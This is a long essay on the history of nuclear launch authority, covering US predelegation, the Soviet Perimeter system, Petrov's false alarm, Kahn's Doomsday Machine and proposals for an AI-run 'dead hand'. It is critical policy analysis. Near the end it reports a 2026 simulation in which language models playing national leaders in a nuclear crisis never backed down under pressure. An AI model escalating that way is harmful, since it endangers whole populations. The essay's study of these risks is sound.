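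In February 1956, President Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a field commander whose radar showed a flock of enemy bombers about to attack him, and asked whether that commander would not use every weapon he had. That April, Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959, he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach him. He worried about giving the commanders too much freedom and was closely involved in drafting the instructions.

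President Kennedy kept these instructions, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Another set of orders, codenamed Furtherance, called from 1957 to 1968 for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. People would still have fired the weapons, but the orders fixed the scale and targets in advance, and they included China even if it had nothing to do with the attack. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changes, and he removed much of the automatic element.

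The last formal predelegation seems to have ended in 1992, when NORAD's commander lost authority to use low-yield weapons in air defense. Kehler says officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made the practice less necessary. Many of the papers are still secret, so nobody outside government can say how much each reason mattered.

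### Bombers that turn back unless told to go on

The Air Force found a way to send up its bombers quickly on a warning without committing itself to an attack. Its chief of staff described the method in 1958 in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. On an alert, crews would take off, fly to a given point on the route to their targets, and return home unless they received a "go" word. Wainstein and colleagues call this method positive control.

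The bombers would have come back if the alarm was false, the radio was broken or the president was dead. About one in twenty would also have turned around in a real war, since the "go" word reached only 95 percent of them in tests. The Air Force accepted this and hoped to reduce the number with better radios.

Takeoff did not commit anyone to an attack, so the chief of staff was willing to let bombers take off without a decision by top leaders. He told the Joint Chiefs that he had already instructed SAC to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defense emergency. He thought this would not carry "the slightest risk" if the alert was false, which was too optimistic. Accidents with nuclear-armed bombers in Spain and Greenland later led Congress to stop training flights with real weapons.

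He saw that missiles were different from bombers. He expected the new radars to be prone to false targets, and he did not want to fire missiles that "could not be turned back". Even now, nobody can recall or disarm an American missile in flight. A bomber crew sent out on a mistaken warning would turn back unless it received an order to attack, but a missile crew cannot undo a launch, so all the checking has to take place before the crew turns its keys.

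### Harold Hering's question

During Richard Nixon's presidency, Major Harold Hering trained to become a Minuteman launch officer. He had served several tours in Vietnam with the Air Rescue Service, flying helicopters under fire to pick up the wounded. In class he asked how he could be sure about a launch order, and the Air Force removed him from training.

The two accounts of his question differ. According to the FAS Public Interest Report, he asked how a crew could know that an order was "properly authorized". According to Slate, he asked how they could know that it was lawful and came from a sane president. The sealed codes are strong evidence that an order is authorized, but they can't show that it is lawful, because an unbalanced president's code is as valid as any other president's.

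According to FAS, Hering accepted the explanation of the two keys and was not particularly suspicious of incoming orders, yet the Air Force began moving him out within 24 hours. He told a board of inquiry that, under his officer's oath, he could obey an order only if it was lawful. The Air Force answered that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". He appealed for two years, lost, left the service and drove trucks. Decades later he told Slate that he would ask the question again, and that perhaps he was "not a good match" for the job.

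Both accounts come from sympathizers. FAS was campaigning against sole authority, and Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote the Slate article, had dedicated a book to Hering. But the events reflect badly on the Air Force however they are read. Hering had not refused an order or said that he would refuse a lawful one. The case therefore shows little about what crews would do with a doubtful order, though it is much better evidence of how the Air Force chose its crews.

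The screening of trainees continued. The U.S. Claims Court (1989) described another trainee, who learned at a briefing in January 1981 that an unprovoked first strike would be against American policy. Afterward he told a captain that he could "turn the key" in response to a valid order. The captain recommended that he continue training while others interviewed him further.

The Air Force's reason was that the threat to retaliate would lose some of its force if Moscow thought American crews might debate an order. But crews chosen this way will probably launch on any order that carries the right codes, and because two votes suffice, a few doubters would not change the outcome. A mass refusal is possible, but nobody knows how likely it is because no president has ever sent the crews a real order.

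### Protecting the commander's control and constraining the commander

The Hering case fits a distinction made in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay by Torges (2026) for the research group Forethought. The essay divides nuclear safeguards into three types. Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised person or machine can control. Soundness of command checks the order itself, either by requiring a second party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges argues that governments have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, which protect the commander's control, but that soundness safeguards constrain commanders, who often resist them and whose consent is usually needed.

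In this scheme, the biscuit, the sealed cards and the coded locks serve integrity. The two-person rule and the votes mostly serve containment, since they limit what one rogue officer can do. Soundness depends on the duty to refuse illegal orders, and the president needs no second signature. Congress could require one. In 1975 Senator Alan Cranston's office drafted a resolution requiring a president to get majority approval from a committee of congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. In 2025 members of Congress introduced several bills to restrict first use, but Dumbacher found few supporters for such legislation.

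Torges's argument explains less well why submarines went without full locks until 1997, or why presidents delegated authority in advance for decades. Both practices weakened the president's control. The fear that weapons would fail to fire when needed seems to have mattered more.

Some officials who doubted a president's judgment added informal checks on launch orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from Nixon. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if an order came in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Neither instruction was binding, and Milley told Congress that the chairman is part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

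In September 2026, American writers were still arguing about what officers owe a president. Military doctrine tells officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but it has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns, as Shulkitas (2026) points out in *The Discipline of Refusal*. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that checking contentious policies is the job of elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military. That is reasonable for most policies, but a reckless and arguably lawful nuclear order could be carried out before any of them had time to respond.

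### The four questions

Fuller automation has probably been possible for decades, because the launch message is short and standardized and a computer can compare codes faster than a person can.

Furtherance is the closest known case of the government adopting an automatic launch system, though people rather than a machine would have carried out the fixed response. Johnson and his advisers pulled back from it because they feared that an inflexible order could turn a mistake into an all-out war. Several people were kept at the keys because of a different fear, that a single officer might fire without authority.

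The president still has full power to decide on a launch. Senior officers can slow a peacetime order and perhaps stop an illegal one, though this has never been tested. Launch crews can stop a forged order but are badly placed to stop a genuine one, because they cannot see what prompted it and their service has tried to select people who will not ask why it was given.

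## The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared, as Eisenhower had when he delegated authority in advance, that a strike on the capital would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. Strategists call this decapitation. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup command system that a leader could switch on in a crisis so that a few officers in a bunker could order the launch if he died. Engineers also designed a version that needed no officers, but people who worked on these systems disagree about whether it ever entered service.

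David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Washington Post who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, explained the fear behind the system to Daily Kos (2009). In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet political leadership a target in a nuclear war, and the Pentagon leaked that part so that Moscow would know. NATO was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Hoffman found agendas from the summer of 1983 for a high-level Soviet commission on military industry, which listed about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

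The project was older than PD-59, however. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that relies heavily on Hoffman's book, dates the start of research to 1974. The Pershings may have sped up the work. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, spent ten days in November 1983 in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, trying to get a radio signal out through the mountain while construction crews blasted rock around him. He showed that it would work, so commanders might be able to run a nuclear war from there. The next year he worked on Perimeter in its final phase of development.

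### From the switch to the silo

Pavel Podvig explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that Soviet forces in peacetime were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. Soviet leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for an order but did not launch any missiles.

If satellites or radars reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's top command body, would set up a conference call. It probably had to include the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to send the preliminary command, the General Staff would wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Only after that could the leaders order a launch, and they could still choose not to. Podvig reports, based on one interview, that they might have dismissed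 a single explosion as an accident.

Perimeter was for the case in which the leaders sent the preliminary command and then died. The command also gave a reserve command post the authority to launch, under certain conditions. By Hoffman's account, three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist of three questions:

- Had someone in authority switched the system on?
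- Had the post lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders?
- Did seismic and other sensors show nuclear explosions?

If all three answers were yes, the officers could fire the command rockets. As these rockets flew, they would broadcast launch orders by radio to the missiles below. Hoffman places the officers' post in a small town outside Moscow, while Beudot places it in the Urals. There may have been more than one post.

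Perimeter kept a crew in the bunker but removed the officers at intermediate command posts from the launch procedure, because its command rockets sent orders straight to the silos. Those officers had been a real check on launch orders. During exercises, Beudot notes, many officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters back to confirm it. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. According to Podvig, only one center obeyed, and the others recognized a mistake. Their caution helped that day, but it could also have delayed a genuine order, which is presumably why the designers wanted to bypass them.

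### The test of November 1984

On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (New York Times, 1993) that it had been an exercise of the whole Perimeter system. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and he wrote that American officials had confirmed key details.

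The General Staff began the exercise by sending what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allowed the station to act by itself. The station sent a launch order to the Kapustin Yar test site, where a command rocket, a converted SS-20, took off and flew to within radio range of the SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan. The rocket relayed the order to one of them, which launched from its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

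Blair wrote that in a real attack, electronic devices at the radio station would register the break in communications and detect nearby nuclear explosions. They would then form the launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly for about half an hour and pass over all the missile fields. Missiles would launch from silos, and even from trucks, without any action by local crews.

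The test is good evidence that the last part of the chain worked, from the radio station to the silo, but much weaker evidence about the bunker. Blair does not describe what the sensors or the people at the station did that day, and the Americans who watched the two rockets could not have seen whether an officer had pressed a button in between.

### Did anyone build the automatic version?

Two Soviet insiders gave the same interviewer opposite answers about whether an automatic launch system was in place. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records a December 1992 conversation with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems. He said that Russia had a system, the "Dead Hand", that would launch all its remaining missiles automatically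 even if every leader and command center was gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. Asked about earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and that someone would activate it only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a leading missile research institute, told John Hines that he and his subordinates had designed that trigger. His director and Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry, approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, apparently after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin. Hines and colleagues wrote in their summary that the trigger "was never realized".

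Korobushin said the automatic system existed, but Surikov, its designer, said Korobushin had persuaded the marshal not to build it. Both interviews survive as summaries from notes, and neither man had documents to support his account. Korobushin may have been describing the design as if it were in service, or he may have wanted an American visitor to believe the system existed. He may also have known of a later version that Surikov did not know about.

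A document from the time supports Surikov. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig (2006) published part of a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the military industry department of the party's Central Committee. Belyakov complained that officials had not paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which senior commanders would activate in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". According to Beudot, Perimeter entered service that same year. Belyakov would hardly have been asking for a fully automated system if Perimeter had been one. Podvig concludes that the idea never had enough support among the leaders and that the Soviet command system never operated that way.

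Hoffman also says that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation and then backed off because even they thought it too risky to entrust the decision to computers. That seems likely, but Surikov did not say why Akhromeev turned him down, and Belyakov wrote of neglect, not fear. A design can also fail because it costs too much or because a marshal does not want a machine doing his job.

Blair's version falls somewhere in between. He wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair and Hoffman agree that there were people in the bunker, but Hoffman's officers decide whether to launch, while Blair's team seems only to operate the equipment. If nothing could launch without the crew, both arrangements would have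 a human in the loop, but in Blair's version nobody would be using any judgment. Yarynich thought the crew would use judgment. According to Beudot, citing Hoffman's book, he saw them as a last layer of sanity, with the possibility of saying no. Podvig says that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the operators had.

Most likely, engineers designed an automatic trigger, the General Staff rejected it, and Perimeter went into service with a crew. The rejection is fairly well supported, but Surikov is the only source for the claims that Akhromeev made the decision and that Korobushin advised him to reject the trigger.

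### Activate and wait

The best argument for Perimeter is that it could have made a mistaken launch less likely. Suppose a Soviet leader hears that missiles will arrive in ten minutes and does not know whether the report is true. Firing on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, but if he waits and the alarm is true, he may die before he can order retaliation. With Perimeter, he gives up little by waiting, because he can switch the system on and the officers in the bunker can retaliate after his death. If the alarm is false, nothing explodes and he switches the system off again.

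Hoffman describes Perimeter as letting the leader pass the launch decision to somebody else. Soviet leaders had reason to want this. According to Beudot, Leonid Brezhnev was terrified of having to decide on a nuclear strike, and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when the system was tested, spent much of his time in a hospital bed.

The value of the option depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it, and the sources disagree sharply about that. Podvig writes that a high-level commission in the late 1960s recommended riding out an attack and that the government rejected launch on warning. At the time, American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet ones in their silos. Soviet radars were also on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming warheads too late to leave much time for a decision. But FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, from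 the late 1990s, says that the Soviet command system was built on launch on warning. Korobushin agreed that his forces were designed to fire before the first warhead landed. Satellites would report a launch about 30 minutes before impact, radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before, and an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites from Moscow. Surikov said instead that the real plan was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications would survive an attack.

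If Podvig is right, Soviet policy was already to wait, and Perimeter made that policy more workable, since a leader who means to ride out an attack needs to know that somebody will be left to give the order. If Korobushin is right, Perimeter gave a leader with 14 minutes a reason not to launch in that time. The argument holds in both cases, though it matters more in the second. None of these accounts describes anyone switching Perimeter on in a real alarm, so there is no evidence that it changed a leader's decision.

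The Soviet government kept the system secret, which Hoffman and Yarynich both considered a dangerous mistake. A threat of certain retaliation deters only people who know about it. An American president who believed that a strike on Moscow would paralyze the Soviet forces might have been tempted to order one, and would have learned of Perimeter only when the missiles arrived. Hoffman says he does not know why the Soviets kept it secret, but he suspects they feared the Americans would target the system if they knew about it.

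Secrecy undermines the argument that Perimeter deterred decapitation strikes, but a Soviet leader who knew about the system could still risk waiting before ordering a launch, whether or not Washington knew about it.

A more serious difficulty is that leaders might activate the system too easily. Podvig points out that the preliminary command is not an order to launch, so they would not need to be very sure of an attack before sending it. This lets them wait before deciding whether to launch, but a doubtful warning could also lead them to give conditional authority, and some of the codes, to a few officers underground. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

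Those officers would have had very little information. They would have taken over only after losing contact with everyone who could tell them what had happened. Their instruments could detect explosions but could not show who had caused them or whether the attack was over. A leader in Moscow might decide that a single explosion was an accident, or that the attack had come from China and not the United States. The crew would have had trouble making either judgment, and little time to try, since another warhead could destroy their antenna at any moment.

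Hoffman expected that well-drilled officers would "naturally push the button" once the conditions on the checklist were met. Yarynich was less sure, because he thought they might see no point in launching if half the world was already in ruins. He knew the system from the inside, so his doubt deserves some weight, but it is hard to see how an army could train a crew to follow a checklist and also rely on the same crew to refuse. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter was also a less certain means of retaliation than its designers wanted.

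### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

Perimeter was not yet in service when the Soviet Union had its most famous false alarm. Podvig's study confirms that Stanislav Petrov was right to call the alarm false, but gives good reasons to doubt that a war depended on his decision. In the popular version, which NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* tells briefly, Petrov may have prevented an all-out nuclear war by ignoring protocol.

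The satellite system, called Oko, had formally entered service only nine months earlier. On the night of September 26, its software reported one missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack. The computers automatically sent the alarm to the headquarters of the early-warning army, and it seems to have reached the General Staff. Petrov therefore could not have kept the warning from his superiors. His own assessment went up the chain after the alarm, as a second opinion.

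His crew found nothing wrong with the equipment or the software, but the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only a few missiles, he considered a surprise attack unlikely, and he knew that the system was new and had raised false alarms before. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

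Petrov's alarm had to pass through three higher headquarters before any decision, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was ready to treat it as real. Even if all three had, the leaders could have done no more than issue the preliminary command and wait for explosions, which would never have come. Korobushin describes a force built to fire before impact, but even in his account an attack was not confirmed until radars had tracked the missiles, and in this case there were none.

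PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) is much harsher. It quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, as saying that the satellites were still being tested and not yet connected to the system for ordering a response. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's finding that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The article is openly hostile to the Western press, but it fairly points out that Petrov's own account of his reasoning varied. In some interviews he said that the rules forbade him to use what the operators saw on their screens, and in others that their failure to see a launch had helped him decide.

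The procedure is only partly reassuring, because Podvig had to reconstruct it largely from memoirs and interviews, and frightened people do not always follow procedure. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who joined the Korobushin interview, recalled that his department regarded the early 1980s as a prewar period and kept someone on duty every night. If the false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds had come two years later and led to a preliminary command, that command would also have activated Perimeter. This would have removed one safeguard, but the bunker crew could still have launched only after explosions and a loss of contact.

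Others besides Petrov also saw through false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his main computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a report of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Podvig thinks it helped that operators knew how unreliable their equipment was and tended to blame it first. If so, improving the sensors has a drawback, because operators will probably be less likely to doubt a false alarm from a system that is rarely wrong.

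### What is known of Perimeter today

Blair wrote in 1993 that the system still existed and that Russia was spending lavishly to modernize it and keep it on alert. Korobushin had said in 1992 that it was off except in a crisis. The two statements are compatible if Blair meant that the equipment was ready for someone to activate. Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In his 2025 study, he treats it as one of several backup channels and warns that today's procedures may differ from the Soviet ones.

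The equipment around Perimeter decayed badly in the 1990s. FAS reports that parts of the command network were at least ten years past their intended life, and that the central system sometimes dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send orders. In January 1997 the defense minister, Igor Rodionov, warned that nobody could guarantee the reliability of the control systems. This was a particular problem for Perimeter, because a loss of contact with Moscow is one of the signs of attack its crew is supposed to look for.

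Russia's stated policy has also moved toward acting on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain, much as American officials did with their own option. The geography that made launch on warning unattractive to the Soviet Union has not changed, and he expects the basic procedure has not either. If he is wrong and Russia now plans to fire on warning, it is not using Perimeter's main benefit, which is that it allows a leader to wait.

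### The four questions

Full automation was probably feasible by the mid-1980s. The 1984 test showed that a rocket could pass a launch order to a missile without a local crew. Surikov's team had also designed a trigger to start the process, but no evidence has appeared that anyone tested the trigger.

The Soviet Union had a formal proposal for automatic launch, whereas the American papers contain none. A party secretary approved the proposal, and a senior official was still pressing for it in 1985. This is the clearest known case of a government rejecting a proposal for an automatic nuclear response. The General Staff probably made that decision. Hoffman's explanation that it did not trust computers to decide on a launch is plausible, but little documentation supports it.

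Perimeter still required a decision by the crew in the bunker, though it could bypass the people at the missile fields. How much power the bunker crew had is unknown. They could apparently have refused to launch, but they would have been cut off from their superiors, and every answer on their checklist would have been yes.

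## The case for automatic retaliation and the shortening of decision time

There are serious arguments for an automatic trigger, although the Soviet General Staff apparently rejected one. An enemy might doubt that a leader would order retaliation once it could no longer save anybody. Even a willing leader might run out of time or die before giving the order. A machine could retaliate within seconds, and persuasion could not stop it.

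### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, took the argument about belief to its limit in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could kill everyone on Earth. It would be buried deep underground and connected, through a computer, to hundreds of sensors across the United States. The device would go off if five nuclear bombs exploded on the country. Unless the computer's code had errors, the device seemed ideal for deterring a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing his own population.

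Kahn then imagined a wider role for the machine, in which Washington published a list of everything the Soviets must not do and programmed the computer to blow up the world at the first violation. Moscow would rush to build its own machine with its own list, and each side would probably use the first paragraph of its list to forbid the other's machine.

He rejected the device because deterrence can fail, and a failure would then kill too many people "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He did not think replacing the computer with human controllers would be enough, because he doubted that any government would pay billions to give a few individuals such power. According to the magazine's editors, he invented the machine to ridicule the common belief that any nuclear war would be total and unstoppable. He had once worried that some colonel would draw up an official requirement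 for it, and was surprised that everyone he asked thought it unacceptable.

Kahn was more worried about what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, which would guarantee that two enemies destroyed each other but would spare everyone else. Some people no longer found the idea bizarre. Kahn's objection still applies to it, though with less force. If a device halves the chance of an attack but makes a failure more than twice as deadly, it increases the expected number of deaths, even before counting the chance that it will go off by mistake.

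### Is a computer's threat easier to believe?

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, saw an advantage in a response that nobody could stop. War on the Rocks, a national security website, quotes his passage on an imaginary "little black box": the "more automatic it is, the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

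Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Everyone first read a version with a vague warning, then one in which Russia threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used either. Some read that Putin would decide whether to fire, and others read that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, already switched on, would fire as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

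The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. With automation, their estimate of the chance that Russia would fire rose by about 12 percentage points, and the share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. But the text included an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement when they repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

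In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read all the versions. On average, they rated a Russian nuclear strike about equally likely whether Putin controlled the weapon (38.5 percent) or a computer did (39.1 percent). Automation still made them slightly less willing to cross the line, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered the share who would support crossing it by about nine percentage points. Stating the nuclear threat openly instead of hinting at it, with Putin still in control, had a larger effect of 0.39 points.

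Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the decision maker, or may have thought a computer would give them a better excuse to back down. The public in the first experiment also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely under automation, but the politicians did not rate it significantly more likely.

These results are fairly weak support for automatic retaliation. The scenario tested blackmail in support of a conquest, where a nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be so reckless. A threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country is much easier to believe, so automating it would add less credibility. The participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government would have to find a way to prove that its system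 was on and had no hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the possible advantage will tempt somebody to build such a system, which they do not recommend.

### Counting the minutes

The argument from time is stronger. Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the American Minuteman silos, and the president wants to launch the Minuteman missiles before the warheads land. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack. The table compares a 30-minute flight with a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 12 minutes.

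| Step | Time it takes | Ends at, 30-minute flight | Ends at, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 minute (assumed) | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Officers assess the data | 3 minutes (assumed) | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| A conference reaches and briefs the president | 4 minutes (assumed) | Minute 8 | Minute 8 |
| The president decides | Whatever is left | Minute 20 at the latest | Minute 2 at the latest |
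| The Pentagon sends the order | 1 minute (recent) | Minute 21 | Minute 3 |
| Crews launch the missiles | 2 minutes (recent) | Minute 23 | Minute 5 |
| The missiles climb to a safe altitude | 7 minutes (historical) | Minute 30 | Minute 12 |

The 12-minute flight time for a submarine-launched missile also dates from the Cold War. Lowther and McGiffin, whose proposal for an American dead hand appears below, use about 15 minutes.

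In the 30-minute case the president has 12 minutes to decide, from minute 8 to minute 20, but this is a generous estimate. In November 1979 officers needed about eight minutes to conclude that their screens were wrong. If assessment took that long instead of three minutes, the president would have seven minutes to decide. A president who waited for radar to confirm the attack would have only five minutes, if radars still give about 15 minutes' notice, as they did in 1960.

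In the submarine case, the president would have to decide by minute 2, before officers had finished assessing the data and before anyone had called. Even an instant decision at minute 8 would get the missiles to safety at minute 18, six minutes too late. A computer that ordered the launch at minute 1 could get them clear at minute 11, but it would be starting a nuclear war on the first report from a satellite.

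If the attack comes from a submarine off the coast, saving the silos may be the wrong goal, because Washington is in more immediate danger. The president would have to decide by minute 11 to get an order out before the first warhead reached the capital, which leaves three minutes for the decision. That is close to the Pentagon's 1981 estimate that commanders would have three and a half minutes before they lost their communications.

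### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther, of the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, thought new Russian and Chinese weapons would make these numbers worse. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, decide which approved response fitted it, and order that response. They pointed out that this went further than Perimeter, because the machine would assess the attack itself. It would also go further than Richard Garwin's plan of around 1980, which left people to judge whether an attack was happening. The system would act while the missiles were still in the air, whereas Kahn's imaginary computer waited for bombs to explode.

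The article's argument was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin also described three alternatives: a force better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, and new American missiles close to enemy borders, to shorten the other side's decision time until it agreed to negotiate. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that they were more concerned about the shrinking decision time than about which option the country chose. Press coverage was less careful. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, and Tangermann, in *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*, described it as giving AI the nuclear codes.

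They quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Later they write that a president may have "at most, six minutes to make a decision." The two figures cannot both apply to the same attack, since detecting the missile and briefing the president would use up most of the six minutes.

The fullest rebuttal, O'Brien's *Whither Skynet* (2019), came a month later. It argued that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance and that an automatic system would make poor decisions anyway. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go. O'Brien replied that a Go player always knows where the pieces are, whereas in a nuclear crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the networks that carry the real data. He accepted that computers should sort intelligence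 for analysts. In 1962, for example, analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship that pointed to warheads in Cuba, but they did not make the connection until the crisis was over.

AI has become far more capable since 2019, but there is no more experience of nuclear war to train or test it on. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged part of this problem when they noted that a Go program learns by playing over and over. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Paul Scharre asked, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" Simulations are a poor substitute, and their results so far are not encouraging. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe an experiment from early 2026 in which three language models played national leaders in a nuclear crisis and never chose to back down under acute pressure. A system limited to responses that a president had already approved might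 behave better, but someone would have to demonstrate that.

The military did not take up the proposal. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody was keener than he was on military AI, "but there is one area where I pause", referring to nuclear command and control (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019). Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, complained that public debate consisted largely of Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets. Lowther and McGiffin did not change their minds, and published a follow-up, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", in War on the Rocks in March 2024.

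STRATCOM has since embraced AI but leaves the launch decision to humans. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" but remain subordinate to humans, according to Hays. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, called AI "integral" to how the command interprets data, according to Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

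### What faster missiles and blinded satellites change

A glide vehicle, one of two quite different weapons called "hypersonic", rides up on a long-range missile and then steers through the atmosphere toward its target. O'Brien points out that over a long path it is slower than an ordinary missile, so the president has more time to decide. Officers would not know until late where each one would land, but they would probably know how many were coming.

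A hypersonic cruise missile runs its engine for the whole flight. At five times the speed of sound it covers roughly 350 miles in six minutes, so it has to be fired from within that distance to hit its target in that time. A ship or submarine in the Atlantic could threaten Washington this way, but the Minuteman fields are too far inland. Washington has also been exposed to cruise missiles for decades, as O'Brien says, and the government has responded by dispersing its leaders.

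Lowther and McGiffin were also worried about stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low, are hard for radar to find, and produce little heat at launch for satellites to detect. These missiles could take away the warning, but automation would not restore it, because a computer cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected.

The threat of attack on the warning system is a more serious change. The United States depends on a few large satellites for its first notice of a launch, and General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, called them "big, fat, juicy targets." China and Russia are developing weapons to attack satellites. Without the satellites, the first warning might come from radar at minute 15, and a president who needed four minutes of briefing would have about one minute to decide. Hays adds that the United States has closed two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia.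 In 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south, and a president might then have only satellite data, with no radar to check it against.

An automatic system would have particular trouble with a silent satellite, because its designers would have to decide in advance how it should respond. If the system ignored the silence, an enemy could defeat it by disabling its satellites. If it treated the silence as a sign of attack, a malfunction or a conventional strike on a satellite could help start a war. Officers would face the same uncertainty, but they could telephone the satellite's operators or wait.

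### Buying time without a machine

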